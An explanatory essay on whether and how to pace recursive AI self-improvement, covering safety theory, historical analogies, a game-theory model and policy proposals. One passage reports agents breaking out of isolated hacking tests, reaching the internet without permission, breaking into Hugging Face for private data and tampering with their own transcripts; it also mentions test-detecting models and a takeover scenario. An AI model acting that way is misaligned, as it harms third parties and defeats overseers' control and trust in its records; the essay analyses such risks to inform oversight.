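The third reply is that AI will make safety research faster. This helps only if safety research keeps pace with the research that makes models more capable. Suppose a safety problem takes two years to solve and the capability that makes it dangerous is three years away. If AI makes safety research three times as fast and capability research ten times as fast, the solution arrives after eight months and the dangerous capability after less than four. The solution would have come a year before the capability, but now it comes more than four months after. Chen and colleagues worry about a gap of this kind because capabilities are easier to measure, while serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

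All three replies still require people to choose the first agent, the judges and the tests used as a proxy for alignment, and to decide how far to trust the results on a more capable successor. The missing theory would help with these decisions, so for now the plan mostly leaves the need for it in place.

If an AI agent wrote a theory of training, people would not have to trust the agent as long as the theory kept making correct predictions about models the agent had never seen. Chen and colleagues propose a version of this, an AI that forecasts a new model's faults from that model's training plan and the faults of earlier models. Developers could train and test the forecaster on existing generations of models. But there have been few generations, and people know only the faults they managed to find, so its training data would not include faults that everyone had missed.

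## Safety work and decisions without a theory

Developers have to decide whether and how fast to pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI) without a theory that predicts what the successors will be like. The case for caution rests on a short argument:

1. Engineers can work ahead of theory when failures are visible, when people survive them, and when repairs come faster than new failures.
2. Fast self-improvement could remove all three conditions.
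3. So either a theory has to come first, or someone has to hold down the pace.

### Steam before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of a coal mine in 1712. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then steam was driving mills, trains and ships.

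In the 1830s the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers often exploded. The institute's experiments refuted one popular explanation, that water on red-hot metal turned into hydrogen, which then blew up. From 1852 the law required yearly pressure tests of steamboat boilers, but disasters still happened. In 1865 more than a thousand people died when boilers on the steamboat Sultana exploded.

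All three conditions held for boilers, though many people died while engineers learned. Explosions were obvious, and people outside their range survived to study the cause. One burst boiler did not make others more likely to burst, so builders and inspectors could take years to find a remedy. They also knew that pressure bursts boilers and could read it on a gauge, an advantage that developers of self-improving AI lack. The example therefore supports the narrower premise that engineers can do without a deep theory if they can measure what leads to failure.

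Manufacturers sold CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators, for more than forty years before anyone suspected that they damaged the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out from theory in 1974, eleven years before other scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. When governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, they still had time to act because the damage was slow and mostly reversible.

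The first premise alone is not quite enough to support the argument's conclusion, because engineers sometimes manage without the three conditions. For example, a builder who doesn't know the exact strength of a beam can use one several times thicker than necessary. In RSI, a comparable margin would mean keeping AI well below the level at which it becomes dangerous, which again means limiting the pace.

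### Do the conditions still hold?

An incident in July 2026 was visible and did little damage, but it showed how a similar one could be harder to detect and do more damage. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, the main record of what they had done.

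In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He does not present this as the result of a model.

Repairs could also fall behind. The release of Claude Mythos in 2026 brought a large jump in AI's hacking ability. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and Khan say that automated AI research might bring jumps of that size every week or even every day. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to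 each person.

One of the three main objections to the second premise is that bottlenecks will keep the process slow. Anthropic points out that more intelligence won't let people learn sooner what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election earlier than a constitution allows. Such delays would slow AI's effects on the world, but many of them would also slow efforts to repair any harm. Inside an AI company, one of the main bottlenecks is people checking the work, so part of the delay that sceptics count on comes from oversight that safety depends on. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code, and Claude now also reviews every proposed change. In a retrospective test, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence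 Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, one of whom expected companies to try to remove people "by all means" once they became the bottleneck.

Another objection is that change will be gradual. A researcher at a frontier AI company told Field and colleagues that people imagine somebody suddenly getting RSI to work, whereas it seems "much more gradual". Gradual change helps because small failures, such as the one in July, can come before large ones. But people have to respond between steps, and a gradual trend can still be fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year.

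The best objection is that AI also speeds up repairs. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Anthropic recently found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, since both are largely digital. Repairs are less likely to keep pace with faults that nobody has a test for, because more AI labour doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether a repair worked.

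So the second premise, that fast self-improvement *could* remove the conditions, is plausible but unproven. Even the possibility may be reason enough for caution when some failures would be permanent. However, the conclusion leaves out the option of working to keep the conditions in place. Giving outsiders access to AI companies can make failures more visible, and running agents on isolated networks can make failures easier to survive. Such measures require neither a complete theory nor a slower pace, although more time would help with most of them.

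### Theory, experiments and time

The argument supports three kinds of work, which compete for the same researchers and money. The case for theory is strongest where tests can't reveal a fault, such as when a successor behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. A theory might also still apply after AI has changed the training methods. But nobody can schedule the discovery of a theory, and Carnot's theory of heat engines came 112 years after Newcomen's engine.

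Experiments on present systems can start now. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The Franklin Institute's experiments are a good precedent, since they removed a false explanation without supplying a general theory. But experiments on present models may miss failures that only a successor is capable of.

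Delaying dangerous capabilities would help both experiments and theory. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment work. Suppose that dangerous capabilities are three years away and a good theory is eight years away. A two-year delay would still leave the theory three years late, but it would give experimenters five years instead of three. With a short delay, experiments therefore deserve most of the extra effort. Theory still deserves a steady share, because the eight-year estimate could easily be wrong and a partial theory might answer one urgent question.

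How developers use a delay also matters. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times, the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring. That work makes failures easier to detect and survive, but it doesn't by itself make the next model more predictable.

### Conditions for starting

At the FAR.AI event in October 2026, the leader of Conitzer's working group wanted specific, achievable conditions for starting RSI. One member left because he could not imagine any reasonable list of conditions. The others continued after receiving assurances that the process was not rigged to reach a particular result.

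The conditions they listed have to be checked in different ways. People can count and fix security holes before RSI starts, but they can only predict whether the resulting AI would take over most of the universe with space probes. The most demanding condition, a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for the world, requires much of the missing theory. That understanding would reduce the need to learn from failures, while fixing security holes makes failures easier to survive.

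The group thought that several conditions would probably have to hold at once. A long list would therefore be very strict, and if nobody could meet one of the conditions, the list would amount to a ban. Conitzer finds the easier conditions unsatisfying without more clarity about the possible outcomes.

### A two-player game

Even if one developer would rather wait, a competitor may not want to. Some people at the event compared this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by making a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. Others disagreed, so Conitzer worked out when the comparison is right.

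In his game, companies A and B each decide whether to start RSI. A company that starts gains a benefit of 1. Each start also causes an expected damage of d to both companies, so if both start, each suffers 2d. These are the results when d is 0.75:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | A: −0.5, B: −0.5 | A: 0.25, B: −0.75 |
| A holds back | A: −0.75, B: 0.25 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A does better by starting whatever B does, getting −0.5 instead of −0.75 if B starts and 0.25 instead of 0 if B holds back. The same is true for B, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both start and get −0.5, although both would have got 0 if neither had started.

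Starting adds 1 − d to a company's own result, whatever the other company does, so it is rational whenever d is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2d, which is negative when d is above 0.5. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when d is between 0.5 and 1. When d is below 0.5, both companies gain from starting, and when d is above 1, a company that starts hurts itself, even if its competitor has already started.

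The answer changes if the risk is shared, so that two starts are no more dangerous than one. This would be true if RSI either always ended in disaster or never did. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn the whole house down, so a tenant whose neighbour is lighting candles anyway may as well light some too.

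With a shared risk and a d of 1.5, each company gets −0.5 if it starts, whatever the other does. If it holds back, it gets 0 when the other also holds back and −1.5 when the other starts. Both holding back and both starting are stable outcomes. A company does better by starting if it thinks its competitor has more than a one-in-three chance of doing so. Reliable ways to check on competitors would be very valuable because they could keep that estimate below one in three. Conitzer suspects that companies could end up in the bad outcome out of habit, because they have always expected each other to push ahead, much as tenants used to lighting tiny candles might keep lighting candles once only huge ones are on sale.

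The value of d is an average over everything that might happen, so it accounts for uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose a catastrophe is 15 times as bad as the benefit of RSI is good, and nothing else causes damage. If one company starting has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, d is 0.3 and both companies should start. At 5%, d is 0.75 and they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 10%, d is 1.5 and neither should start. No existing method can tell these three probabilities apart for a real company. If the two companies disagree about d, the more optimistic one starts.

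With the same numbers and a 5% risk, a company acting alone can expect a payoff of 0.25 from starting at once. If it could first find out for certain whether RSI would be catastrophic, it would start only in the safe cases and could expect 0.95. Waiting to find out would be worthwhile as long as the delay lowered that payoff by less than 0.7. But if the risk is shared and a competitor starts anyway, the knowledge is worth nothing to the company, because holding back no longer prevents the catastrophe.

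In practice, unlike in the game, there may never be a moment when a company presses a button, although Conitzer notes that people could create one by defining a clear red line. He doesn't claim to know d, and he thinks nobody understands the risks of RSI well enough to call it safe.

### Seeing, slowing and adapting

Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities, which correspond fairly closely to the three conditions for working ahead of theory.

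The first step is to let outsiders see what happens inside AI companies, because companies use their newest models internally before anyone else sees them. Companies would report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, how they decide whether to expand a new model's internal use, and what incidents have occurred. Independent auditors could also work inside the companies, much as US nuclear inspectors do at power plants.

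The second priority is to steer and constrain the process. Governments could limit how much capabilities rise in a given period, prepare to pause particular workloads in data centres, and require companies to run certain tests on networks with no outside connection. The testing requirement is a direct response to incidents like the one in July.

Finally, society would have to adapt. Chan and colleagues suggest emergency plans, better defences against biological attacks, and the careful use of AI to speed up government. They want these in place early because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

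Fist and Khan would limit any slowdown to the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. They would identify these kinds and give companies incentives to move people and compute from them to safety research and practical uses of AI. Limiting automated AI research might then not slow innovation overall. They warn that without such preparation, politicians could respond to a crisis with crude measures, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres. One of their seven goals is for the United States to extend its lead so that it has more time to manage the risks, but this could mean speeding up the research they want to slow.

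### Thresholds and waiting periods

AI companies have set their own thresholds. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The newest version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. One threshold is reached if AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which capabilities improve.

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" rather than on current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

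METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The threshold is hard to apply because METR's October estimate, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, ranges from well below a doubling to well above it. The threshold also gives little warning if a company can confirm only months later that it has been crossed.

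A threshold also has to lead to action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal "speed limit" to prevent full RSI, along with risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in companies and a general slowing of the frontier. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

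In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, there will be six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. The table shows how much time different waiting periods would add, and how often a new model could help to build the next one.

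| Waiting period | Time added over six generations | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 26 |
| 60 days | about 1 year | 6 |
| 90 days | about 1½ years | 4 |

A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations, so it rules out the growth curves in Ord's analysis that reach infinity. But a two-week wait would still allow 26 generations a year, which is extremely fast. The previous model can also keep doing research during the wait, so the rule slows a company's research only a little when the new model is only slightly better.

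A California bill would make a similar rule compulsory. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in December 2026. It covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), these companies would have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate frontier research. The bill would also limit the share of their compute they could use for such research, including for running AI agents. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

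The growth equation gives a rough estimate of what the compute limit could do. Halving the compute available for research multiplies the speed of progress by 0.5^λ, so if λ is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 41% longer. The returns to research effort, r, stay the same, so the limit would delay progress but would not make an accelerating process fade.

### A pause, a ban or more transparency

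Some people want developers to stop altogether. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They would also have to detect cheating. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the company still understates the risks and the barriers to controlling them.

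By November, Amodei was calling a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, which is hard to reconcile with the June essay. He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

That month a group that included the psychologist Steven Pinker and several Nobel laureates signed a statement condemning Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". The chair and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, also signed. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of warning the public about RSI while pursuing it, and of abandoning earlier promises to pause unsafe development.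 The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop immediately and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

Conitzer's game helps locate the disagreement. If the risks add up and d is above 1, Aguirre is right that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. If the risk is shared and a competitor will start anyway, stopping alone achieves little, which is roughly Anthropic's position. If Amodei is right that people can build the technology safely, d may be low enough to make starting rational. The institute also reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. If one company's RSI accounted for even a tenth of that risk, or 1%, d would be above 1 for anyone who considers extinction more than a hundred times as bad as the benefit is good.

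Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026, as ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Their official summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. People who evade the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison.

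The summary does not mention self-improvement, though the pause would stop much of it. Casar later called a narrower ban on RSI a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, November 2026). The effect of such a ban would depend on how it defined RSI. A ban on any use of AI to build better AI would cover tools that most developers use every day, while a ban on only full RSI would let companies continue until people had almost no part left in the work.

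The researchers in Field and colleagues' study raised the same difficulty. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about red lines, which are limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the actual danger. Others thought a limit could be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. Supporters might cite a former employee of a frontier company, who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

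Almost all of the 25 researchers interviewed favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. The figures don't show what the field as a whole thinks now, because 182 researchers were invited and the interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the recent acceleration. The preference still makes sense, because transparency is useful whether progress speeds up dramatically or stalls. But a report can't by itself stop a dangerous project, and a government that receives one still has to decide what to do.

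Stronger controls also have drawbacks. A long delay could mean many more deaths like that of Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown that only careful developers respect would let the least careful catch up. Some of the interviewed researchers feared that enforcing red lines would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow down every company except its favourite, which would then face less competition and perhaps less scrutiny as it pursued RSI.
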